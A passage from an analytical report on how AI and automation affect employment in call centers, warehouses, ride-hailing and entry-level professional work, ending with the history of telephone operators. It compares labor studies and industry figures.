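| The Straits Times, from the industry association | Philippine contact centers and business process management | 2025 | Up about 60,000, to 1.68 million |
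| Jamaica Gleaner | Jamaican outsourcing | Two years to mid-2026 | Down about 20,000, to 40,000 |

The sources count different things. Revelio Labs compiles its database from public employment records, according to the World Economic Forum's company profile, *Revelio Labs*. The database probably covers some countries better than others, because some workers appear less in public records. The association counts workers by industry rather than occupation, and even its contact-center category includes other outsourced office work, so some of the 60,000 new workers may be processing medical records or invoices. The association also promotes the industry, so it has a reason to sound optimistic, though it has recently published some unwelcome forecasts.

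Employment growth in the Philippine outsourcing industry is slowing. It was 8.2% in 2023 and about 4.4% in 2025, according to Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox*. Forecasts in *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (Cruz, 2026) imply growth of about 3% in 2026 and 1.5% in 2027, when the industry would employ 1.99 million people. For 2028, the industry association IBPAP gives a range of 1.85 to 2.14 million. At the low end, employment would fall by about 7% from 2027.

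The association's previous plan called for 2.5 million workers and $59 billion of revenue in 2028. Its president, Jack Madrid, attributed the cut to AI, changes in what buyers want, and competition from countries such as South Africa, Egypt and Colombia. Punongbayan thinks the association was partly correcting an overambitious target, because reaching 2.5 million workers would have required growth of about 9.6% a year.

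The association has cut its forecasts for jobs and revenue by almost the same proportion, although it describes its new strategy as a shift toward more value per worker. The old plan implied about $23,600 of revenue per worker in 2028, and the new range implies $23,400 to $23,600. The similar cuts could mean that clients will send less work to the Philippines, or that AI helps workers do more but clients get the benefit through lower prices.

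The evidence is much thinner for India, which has the world's largest outsourcing industry. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation is starting to replace tasks that workers in both countries used to do. Nearshore Americas reports that the Indian IT company HCLTech recently opened a new site in the Philippines, and that Wipro, another Indian IT company, suspended about 400 workers in Cebu late last year, citing poor performance. These events don't show whether India's large IT companies are hiring more or fewer people overall.

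Slok notes that unemployment fell from around 7% to 6% in India and from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines between 2021 and July 2026. He argues that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, it would show up in these two countries first. But 2021 was a pandemic year, so unemployment was likely to fall anyway. And like the insurance clerk in the earlier example, people who lose office jobs there may end up in worse work rather than unemployed.

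### Can both sets of figures be right?

Work may be moving from rich countries to cheaper ones. The decline that Revelio Labs found began in high-income countries, and AI may itself make offshoring easier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant improved agents' English, especially outside the United States. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune in May 2026 that AI may be making it easier to hire workers in other countries by lowering language barriers. The article also cites earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%.

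Relocation can't explain everything, because it would leave the worldwide number of jobs about the same, or raise it if cheaper agents led companies to hire more of them. Revelio Labs also finds that call-center employment in middle-income countries followed the same path as other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar employment has kept growing.

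This comparison is the best evidence that AI is involved, because a recession or a change in exchange rates would probably have affected other office jobs in those countries too. It doesn't rule out causes specific to call centers, such as customers switching to websites and apps that don't use AI.

Workers can also lose their jobs when companies move work from one low-cost country to another. Jamaica has lost a third of its outsourcing jobs in two years. Epstein blames low productivity, Hurricane Melissa and a shortage of available workers, and says AI had nothing to do with it. His predecessor at the industry association said that many of the lost jobs were at large global companies that had moved work to countries with better incentives. Epstein has an interest in reassuring investors, but his explanation is plausible.

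Slok argues that call-center employment in the Philippines has grown because AI has made customer service cheaper, so companies buy more of it. He notes that this employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled. But most of those years came before generative AI, and growth has slowed since it arrived. Employment in the industry has also fallen worldwide, so while extra demand may well be helping the Philippines, it doesn't seem to be making up for losses elsewhere.

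Total employment can also hide a drop in entry-level hiring. Forrester says that companies need fewer entry-level customer service workers and expect more of those who remain. Punongbayan cites a Stanford study of American payroll data up to June 2026, in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 lagged in AI-exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones. The main reason was weaker hiring, though the researchers don't claim that AI caused it. Another Stanford report found a split between younger and older workers in customer support, according to Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO*. Nobody has published Philippine outsourcing employment by age, which would be needed to check whether the same thing is happening there.

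Beginners gain the most from AI assistance yet get fewer jobs. The simple customer contacts on which they used to learn are the easiest to automate, so a company may prefer to keep experienced agents for the rest, even if the assistant would help a beginner more.

The figures might also differ because the effects of AI take time to appear. The Philippine totals run only to the end of 2025, while Revelio Labs's data continue into 2026 and show the decline getting steeper. Large operators are still at an early stage of using AI to cut costs. TP, a global call-center company, aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cuts, and the chief executive of TaskUs, another outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25–50%.

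Philippine employers can also delay layoffs by putting workers on "floating status", an unpaid suspension of up to six months that doesn't formally end their employment. Former employees of TTEC, an American outsourcing company, allege that it did this to at least 1,500 people. If official employment counts include suspended workers, they overstate how many people have work. Together with the Wipro case, this comes to about 1,900 people, or 0.1% of the industry, so the practice would have to be far more common than the known cases to noticeably affect the industry's employment count.

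The most likely explanation for the conflicting evidence is that call-center employment is shrinking slowly worldwide, while the Philippines is still gaining some of the remaining jobs. This would fit the wider studies that Punongbayan cites. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and employment in the United States as of June 2026, and an ILO review that month found large-scale displacement was still limited. Call-center workers are a small part of any country's workforce, so their number could fall for years without much effect on national totals.

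### Where call-center workers go

Revelio Labs also looked at where call-center workers in middle-income countries went when they changed jobs. Only 10.8% of those who moved went into technical support, software and data, or customer success (helping business clients get more out of a product they have bought). Median pay rose by 7–13% in these moves. Half of the movers went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

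There are jobs for many of these workers, but most pay less than their old ones. The number of better-paid office jobs is growing in the same countries, so the problem for most call-center workers is getting one. Punongbayan argues that governments should judge retraining by whether people find jobs, keep them and earn more, and that employers should pay for apprenticeships to replace the simple work that recruits used to learn on.

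Call centers have always had high turnover, so many of the people who moved probably chose to leave. Workers who lose their jobs may do worse. Even before AI, few call-center workers may have reached the better-paid roles. Still, the findings count against assuming that workers whose calls are automated will move up to supervising the software.

### American proposals to restrict offshore call centers

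Philippine call centers could also lose work because of American policy. In July 2025, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the bipartisan *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025), employers would have to give the Department of Labor 120 days' notice before moving call-center work abroad. The department would publish a list of companies that moved work abroad, and those companies would be ineligible for new federal grants and guaranteed loans. Call centers would also have to tell customers where they are or whether they are using AI, and transfer customers to a center in the United States on request.

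The FCC (2026), the American communications regulator, voted in March to seek comment on new customer service rules. Its draft notice proposes to limit the percentage of customer service calls that phone, cable and satellite television companies handle offshore, and to require agents to be proficient in "American Standard English". The law firm Steptoe notes that the regulator is also considering whether to apply some of the rules to other businesses that call or text consumers.

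Neither proposal had taken effect when Punongbayan wrote in November 2026, but he suggests that the prospect of restrictions could lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines. That possibility makes it harder to tell how much of the industry's slowdown comes from AI. The prospect of restrictions doesn't explain the start of the worldwide decline, because employment had already begun falling in 2024.

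Restrictions on offshoring could also speed up automation. Instead of hiring an American for nearly $3,000 a month, a company that now pays a Filipino agent a few hundred dollars might give the work to software, which would help neither group of workers. The Senate bill partly guards against this by letting customers ask for a transfer to a center in the United States, but they may not bother for many simple requests.

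## Warehouses, driving and delivery

Moving parcels and passengers is physical work, unlike call-center work, which is done entirely through a computer. AI software can take over only part of it, and automating the rest requires equipment that someone has to build, buy and maintain. Logistics is therefore a harder test of the claim that AI now does the work of the large service sectors that usually absorb displaced workers.

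### Why people turn to this work first

The insurance clerk in the earlier example, who opened a snack stall, might have signed up with a delivery app instead if she had owned a motorbike. Platform work usually requires a license, a phone and a vehicle. It pays from the first trip, and nobody has to decide to hire her. Most platforms pay per trip, so an idle driver costs them almost nothing and they have little reason to turn applicants away. A call center pays its agents even while they wait for calls, so it hires only as many as it needs.

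Warehouses don't hire everyone who applies, but they require little experience and take on many people at once. Amazon plans its largest seasonal hiring ever for Christmas 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers*).

China had 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers in 2024, up from 4.4 million two years earlier, Khaleej Times reported. Uber paid about 8.8 million drivers a total of $20.8 billion, including tips, in the second quarter of 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review. That averages roughly $790 a month per driver, so many of them probably drive part-time or live in countries where pay is low.

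There is less evidence on what these people did before. Reuters' *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace* describes a 36-year-old in Wuhan who began driving part-time when construction work slowed, and China Policy notes that many laid-off Chinese workers have turned to ride-hailing. The evidence is firmer for American trucking. *End of the Road?* (Salman, 2025) cites research in which people without a job were the largest group entering trucking. Many others came from construction or from other jobs moving goods.

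### Software that assigns the work

Dispatch software has spread furthest, because it needs little hardware beyond a phone. A ride-hailing app does what a taxi company's dispatcher used to do. In warehouses, software tracks how people work and increasingly helps managers plan. Amazon's Project Eluna, for example, is an AI agent that helps warehouse operators make decisions (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*). *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), based on 16 interviews at Amazon warehouses, finds that the tracking tends to reduce people to numbers and that some workers resist it with what they call "tricks".

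This software replaces dispatchers and some supervision, but people still do the driving, lifting and carrying. In ride-hailing, its use has so far come with more jobs. NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* shows that American self-employment in taxi and ride-hailing services rose from about 200,000 in 2013 to over 1.2 million in 2019, as Uber expanded from city to city.

### Robots that move and pick goods

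Amazon has over a million robots and more than 1.5 million full- and part-time employees, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). Most of the robots only transport things. Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012, and since then small machines have driven under shelves, lifted them and carried them to workers. The workers walk less as a result, but they still pick out the items that customers ordered.

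Picking is harder to automate because the items vary and sit in crowded bins. 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a report on a Chinese business news site, says Amazon has only thousands of robotic arms that can grasp goods or parcels, though the company expects to more than double that number this year. One of them, Vulcan, has a sense of touch and takes items from the highest and lowest shelves. In early 2025 it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9%. That rate excludes the roughly 19.4% of requests that went to people because the robot couldn't plan how to get the item out. If it attempted all the others, it completed roughly 73% of requests.

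When a robot fails to pick an item, the shelf can need another trip to a human picker, which adds traffic on the warehouse floor. So a robot that handles three-quarters of the picks probably saves less than three-quarters of the labor. Some designs are abandoned early. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system of coordinated robotic arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by the following February.

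People still load the trucks at a Delaware warehouse with about 6,000 robots, according to WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots*. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that more of the work at a site in Tracy, California, is now monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. There may not be many such jobs. Futurism cites a manager at another robot-heavy site who counted only about 100 jobs overseeing robots among 2,500 employees.

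The price of the equipment is a bigger obstacle for smaller companies. Issue Number One (2026), a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school, describes warehouse automation as a costly solution to labor shortages. One company it covers says automation helps maintain its headcount.

The average number of employees at an Amazon facility fell from 1,000 in 2020 to 670 in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis that The Washington Times (2025) reported. The drop overstates the effect of robots, because Amazon has also opened many smaller delivery sites (Fortune, 2025). Fortune also distinguishes between cutting existing jobs and not creating new ones, but as with call centers, less hiring leaves fewer openings for people who have lost jobs elsewhere.

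Evidence on warehouse pay is weak. MH&L News' *Survey* (2025) reports that 49% of more than 400 workers said they got raises due to automation. But the survey was run by Exotec, which has an interest in the answer because it sells warehouse robots, and a survey of current workers leaves out anyone who lost a job. The evidence on injuries is better. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes a study in which Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than its traditional ones, but 77% more minor ones.

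### Vehicles without drivers

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was open to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It has about 4,000 cars and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Even if each of those 20,000 cars did the work of three drivers, they would replace 60,000 people, equal to 0.7% of the number of people Uber pays.

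The most detailed figures come from California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave about 1.53 million rides there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But its cars carried no passenger for 47.9% of their miles in the state in the third quarter. They also stopped for help from remote staff about 4 times per 100 rides. The number of these stops per mile didn't fall from the previous quarter, so for now Waymo needs more human help as its cars drive more.

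Drivers do more than drive, as GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) notes. A robotaxi can't lift a suitcase into the trunk or help a frail passenger to the door. Deliveries also often need someone to carry the parcel up the stairs.

Faults in the technology can affect many cars at once. *(Robots) serve the people* reports that dozens of Baidu's robotaxis froze in Wuhan in March 2026 and blocked traffic. The Chinese technology company has had around 1,000 robotaxis in the city for well over a year. A human driver's mistake rarely involves more than a few vehicles, but one software error could leave a company liable for accidents across a whole fleet. This gives both regulators and companies a reason to expand slowly. In Qingdao, the driverless vans of Neolix, another Chinese company, may drive at any time but can deliver only in off-peak daytime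 hours. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months this year.

### What a driver costs in two countries

The savings from removing a driver depend on what the driver earns. Suppose a driver completes 300 trips a month at 4.25 miles each, Waymo's average trip length in California in the third quarter, for a total of 1,275 paid miles. The table below uses the call-center pay from the previous section as a rough guide to local wages, with the bottom of the range for the Philippines.

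The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* cites projections that robotaxi companies will probably have to charge about $1 per mile to make money at scale. Human-driven rides in the United States cost about $3.25 per mile.

| | United States | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's monthly pay | $2,866 | $243 |
| Driver's pay per paid mile | $2.25 | $0.19 |
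| Left from a $1 fare for the car, fuel and platform | Nothing | $0.81 |

To save money, the sensors, computers and remote staff that replace a driver have to cost less than the driver's pay, which is $2.25 per paid mile in the United States and 19 cents in the Philippines. A robotaxi charging $1 per mile would therefore undercut an American driver, but a Filipino driver could match that price and have 81 cents left for all other costs. If the cost of replacing a driver fell by 20% a year, it would take about 11 years to fall from $2.25 to 19 cents per paid mile.

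The top of the Philippine pay range, $1,948, would give $1.53 per mile and reverse the result, but few drivers are likely to earn that much. The $1 fare is also far off. Waymo's rides in the San Francisco Bay Area average $19.69, compared with $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*.

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to wages in this way. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026) compares similar American manufacturers on either side of state borders and finds that a 10% higher minimum wage raises robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average. But Wuhan got one of the world's largest robotaxi projects even though Chinese drivers earn much less than American ones. In *A Comparative Study of Robotaxi Implementation in San Francisco and Wuhan*, Lin, Dong and Tang (2025) conclude that government support and infrastructure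 explain the spread of robotaxis in the two cities better than technology does. Low wages may therefore delay driverless vehicles by many years in some countries but hardly at all in others.

### Drivers' pay where robotaxis have arrived

The best evidence on pay comes from Wuhan, where Yu et al. used over 200,000 daily observations of taxi drivers and their income to estimate the short-run effect of robotaxis. They compared changes in income between drivers who were more and less affected (a difference-in-differences design) and found that robotaxis reduced the average taxi driver's daily income by 10.9%. In a survey, drivers also linked robotaxis to longer hours, more stress and a greater wish to find other work.

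This is a large effect for a small fleet. Wuhan has an estimated 24,000 cab drivers (Fortune, 2024), or roughly 24 for each Baidu robotaxi. Robotaxis can work longer hours than people, and a company entering a market may charge little to attract riders. Maryland Smith (2026) describes a model in which Uber and Lyft then have to match the newcomer's low prices, so drivers could lose income even on trips that no robotaxi takes.

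American figures are less conclusive. Gridwise, which tracks drivers' earnings, has published two year-over-year comparisons of hourly pay. The earlier figures, for July 2025, appear in The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*.

| | July 2025 | Gridwise's 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −1.7% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.7% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −0.4% |
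| United States | +1.0% | +1.8% |

Drivers' pay fell in all three robotaxi cities while it rose nationally. But the falls were smaller in the later report, even though Quartz reports that Waymo's trip volume quadrupled in 2025. If robotaxis were the main cause, we would expect the falls to grow as trips increased. Pay also fell by 5.3% in Austin in the earlier comparison, when The Rideshare Guy counted only about 100 Waymo cars there. Something else was probably also reducing pay in these cities.

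### Crowding before the machines arrive

One possible explanation is the number of human drivers. Fortune (2017) reported on an Oxford study which found that Uber's arrival raised employment among both waged and self-employed drivers but cut the earnings of waged taxi drivers by as much as 10%. That drop is close to the estimate for Wuhan, even though no driverless cars were involved. Uber's own drivers earned more, which the researchers attributed to the app matching drivers with customers efficiently.

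Such gains are less likely when people take up driving because other work is scarce. If Chinese passengers had spent the same amount on rides in 2024 as in 2022, the increase from 4.4 million to 7 million drivers would have cut drivers' average income by 37%. The real fall was probably smaller, since spending may have grown and many registered drivers may hardly drive. But even a third of that effect would be larger than the one Yu et al. attribute to robotaxis. Platforms can reduce incomes further by cutting bonuses when they have plenty of drivers.

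If AI displaces office workers and some of them turn to driving, the added competition could lower drivers' pay long before anyone automates driving.

American trucking shows the opposite response. Salman measured how many Facebook friends people in different parts of New York State had in places where robotaxis operated. In areas where these ties were one standard deviation stronger (a typical difference between areas), the share of people with commercial driver's licenses fell by 9% relative to the average. The drop was larger among young drivers, and Salman found no similar effect for local delivery or bus drivers. Robotaxis in San Francisco take no freight from truckers in New York, so the share probably fell because people expected trucking jobs to disappear.

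In a related analysis, truckers in more exposed areas worked longer hours and earned more. Truckers have to invest in a commercial license, so they have more reason to consider how long the job will last than someone who signs up to work through an app to pay this month's rent. Salman points out that the fear of automation could be self-fulfilling, because a shortage of truckers raises wages and gives companies more reason to automate.

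## Advice and entry-level professional work

Lawyers, accountants and tax advisers need far more training than truckers, usually several years of study and professional exams. Few laid-off factory workers could move into these jobs. Law firms, banks, accounting firms and consultancies instead hired graduates, including many whose parents had worked on farms or in factories.

If AI takes over professional work, the first effect may well be fewer openings rather than dismissals, as can happen in call centers. The loss would fall on people still at university, who don't appear in layoff counts.

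### The work of a junior lawyer

Suppose a shop owner wants to end a lease early and the landlord objects. The hours in this table are invented, but the tasks are typical of a small dispute.

| Task | Who does it | Hours before AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what the client wants | Experienced lawyer | 1 | 1 |
| Read the lease and the letters | Junior | 3 | 0 |
| Look up the law | Junior | 2 | 0 |
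| Draft the advice and a reply to the landlord | Junior | 2 | 0 |
| Check the software's draft against the documents | Junior | 0 | 1 |
| Approve the advice and negotiate | Experienced lawyer | 2 | 2 |

Language models can do the reading, searching and drafting because all of it is text. They are less useful for finding out things no document mentions, such as that the shop owner would happily stay for a lower rent. Someone also has to answer for the advice if it is wrong, and in many countries only a licensed lawyer can represent the client in most courts. Similarly, software can compare funds and draft a financial plan, but a regulated firm usually remains responsible for whether the plan suits the client. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* notes that concerns such as privacy and liability restrict the use of AI more in law, finance and medicine than in programming or freelance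 editing.

Cheaper advice could bring in people who now go without it. If a junior costs $100 an hour and an experienced lawyer $300, the price of the lease case falls from $1,600 to $1,000, assuming the software costs almost nothing. The next table shows a firm that handled 100 such cases a year. In the last row, each 1% cut in price brings in about 2% more clients.

| | Cases | Junior hours | Experienced lawyers' hours |
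|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 700 | 300 |
| With AI, same number of clients | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| With AI, new clients attracted by the lower price | 256 | 256 | 768 |

With the new clients, the firm has slightly more work in total than before AI, but junior hours still fall by 63%. It would need seven times as many clients to keep its juniors as busy as before. So even if demand for legal advice responds strongly to price, most of the new work may go to experienced lawyers. Some potential clients may also ask a chatbot instead of hiring a law firm.

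Firms could let juniors meet clients and negotiate sooner, especially if experienced lawyers became scarce. AI might help juniors do this, since the weakest call-center agents gained most from their AI assistant. But juniors have traditionally learned judgment by doing the reading and drafting. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, has asked where future senior leaders would come from if junior roles disappeared, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

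### How much professional work AI can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for two other leading models.

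Suppose a firm has 100 projects that would each take a person 20 hours. It gives them all to an AI agent, and someone spends two hours checking each result. If a result isn't good enough, a person does the project from scratch.

- At a success rate of 2.5%, the firm needs 2,150 hours of human work, which is more than the 2,000 it needed without AI.
- At 41.3%, it needs about 1,370 hours, a saving of 31%.

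In this example, AI saves work only if it succeeds more than 10% of the time, so a year of progress took it from useless to quite valuable. The actual saving could be larger, because a failed attempt may still contain usable work.

The index is an imperfect guide to how well AI agents can do advisory work. Its freelance projects include a lot of design, video and data analysis, and the client has already written down what they want. The index therefore doesn't test whether an agent can find out what a confused client needs. The projects also don't require anyone to hold a license or accept liability for the result.

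Economic policy advice shows a similar division of tasks. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers when it had roughly 35 staff, estimated in November 2026 that about 10 people with AI could handle much of its analytical work. He thinks analysis and writing are more exposed than meetings, testimony and persuasion. But Casey Mulligan, another former council economist, said AI tools he built in two federal offices helped increase demand for economists, EconoTimes reports.

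### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on entry-level jobs is the Stanford payroll study mentioned in connection with call centers, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to language models.

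Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

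The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in these jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, as did young workers in other jobs. The decline in employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge people get from formal education than knowledge they get from experience, which would explain why age makes such a difference.

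These results cover all exposed occupations, including programming and customer service. Lawyers have relatively low exposure among jobs that people can do from home, while bookkeeping clerks have relatively high exposure. But the score covers the whole occupation, and junior lawyers probably do more of the exposed tasks than partners do.

*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, finds a similar result in government records. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries, measured state by state, fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring fell. It stayed stable in less exposed industries. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce it is measured against had shrunk.

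In another Census Bureau paper, *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) measured each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates usually got before language models spread. For graduates in the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Most of these graduates can still find work, but many of the jobs fall short on pay.

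### Studies that find little or no effect

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) includes information on who uses AI, which the American payroll data lack. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, financial advisers and legal professionals.

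A Danish study compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after chatbots arrived. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out any larger than 2% in either direction. None of the 11 occupations studied showed a significant effect. Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

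This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopted AI and stopped hiring juniors. It is weaker evidence about AI's total effect, because comparing adopters with non-adopters misses changes that affect both. A law firm without AI might hire fewer juniors because it lost clients to a rival that uses AI, or because it expects to need fewer people soon. The records also end in December 2024, ten months before the best AI agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

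Chatbots had already changed the work. About 17% of users at workplaces with an AI initiative had taken on new tasks, such as checking the software's output. 85% of users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job, which may explain why their hours didn't change.

As Brookings describes it, the Budget Lab at Yale's first report covered the whole American economy in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly changed, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs didn't grow. The lab updates the analysis regularly, and in October 2026 it still found no connection between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes.

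This is consistent with the payroll study, in which employment in the most exposed occupations also grew by about 4% overall. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers comes to only about 1% of everyone in the sample. The Budget Lab's researchers say their method could miss a small, contained disruption but would detect a widespread one.

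Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied unemployment among young graduates in the summer of 2026, when AI was in much wider use. It was no higher than the usual summer peak. It also didn't rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees, even counting those who wanted a job but weren't searching. But unemployment figures don't capture whether graduates are taking worse jobs, and the Census Bureau's earnings figures suggest that some are.

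The most optimistic evidence comes from France, where Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, compared firms before and after they adopted AI between 2017 and 2020. After adoption, sales rose and so did employment, even in occupations that researchers had classed as replaceable by AI. But employment fell for some uses of AI, including administrative processes. The adopters may also have grown by taking business from rivals, and the study covers a period before generative AI could draft contracts.

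### Does the payroll sample represent the country?

ADP's customers tend to be large firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In the ADP data, employment of young workers grew 13.2 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the gap was only 2.2 points and could have been zero.

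But in professional, information and financial services, which include most paid advice, the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. The disagreement comes mainly from education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of that growth. The rest may mean that schools, hospitals and government offices hired graduates whom banks and consultancies didn't.

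### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Two economists at Google, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), present the main challenge to the AI explanation in *Looking for the Ladder*. They point out that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, over six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. Almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI sold a version of ChatGPT for companies. They find it implausible that firms could have reorganized their work around AI so quickly.

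They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to the young. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year with no hiring or firing would shrink the 22–25 group by a quarter, because its oldest members would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would arrive. Every other age group would stay the same size. In their data, advertisements for junior and senior jobs fell roughly in parallel.

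In a February 2026 reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the Stanford researchers accept that other causes probably contributed to the decline before 2024. When they compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm, the decline became significant only in 2024. They reject interest rates as the main explanation because the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and because the gap kept widening after rates stabilized and then fell. However, their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. *You're (not) Hired* attributes at most a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025 to monetary policy.

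The August 2026 update of the payroll study tests several explanations by adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth, using data from firms observed since 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
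| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Over-hiring during the pandemic explains some of the fall from the peak. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) notes that American tech employment grew sharply in the early 2020s and has since weakened. In the payroll data, exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020 and then lost about 30, so about 17 points of the fall can't be a return to normal. Leaving out tech firms or computer occupations makes little difference to the results.

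Remote work could matter because a job that people can do from home can often be done from another country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar decline in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and file clerk, so offshoring can't be the whole explanation. But Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between remote work and unemployment in 2026.

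Adjusting for education reduces the gap most, by about half, and the remaining gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 95% level. If something other than AI has hurt graduates since 2022, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better guide to AI's effect. But AI may be hurting graduates because it can do what they learned at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The Economic Policy Institute doubts that AI is the main cause because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. That is a good reason not to blame AI for the weak job market as a whole, but it doesn't explain why young people's employment fell in occupations exposed to AI while it grew in others.

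## Where displaced workers ended up before, and why speed matters

Generative AI is too new for anyone to know what happens to people whose occupation it takes over. In most earlier waves of displacement, the next generation eventually found work in the local economy, but many of the people who had lost their jobs never fully recovered.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. They connected each call by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next 20 years AT&T, the dominant phone company, installed mechanical switches in more than half of the national network, and callers began dialing for themselves. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) followed both the women who were already operators and those who came of age later.

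AT&T's local companies made the change one city at a time. Larger cities usually went first, but similar places could switch many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used these differences in timing to compare 2,845 cities of no more than 100,000 people before and after the change. When a city switched, the number of young operators there fell by 50–80% almost at once. That removed about 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, whom phone companies mostly hired. Because turnover was high, the change may have closed off a first job to 10–15% of some cohorts.

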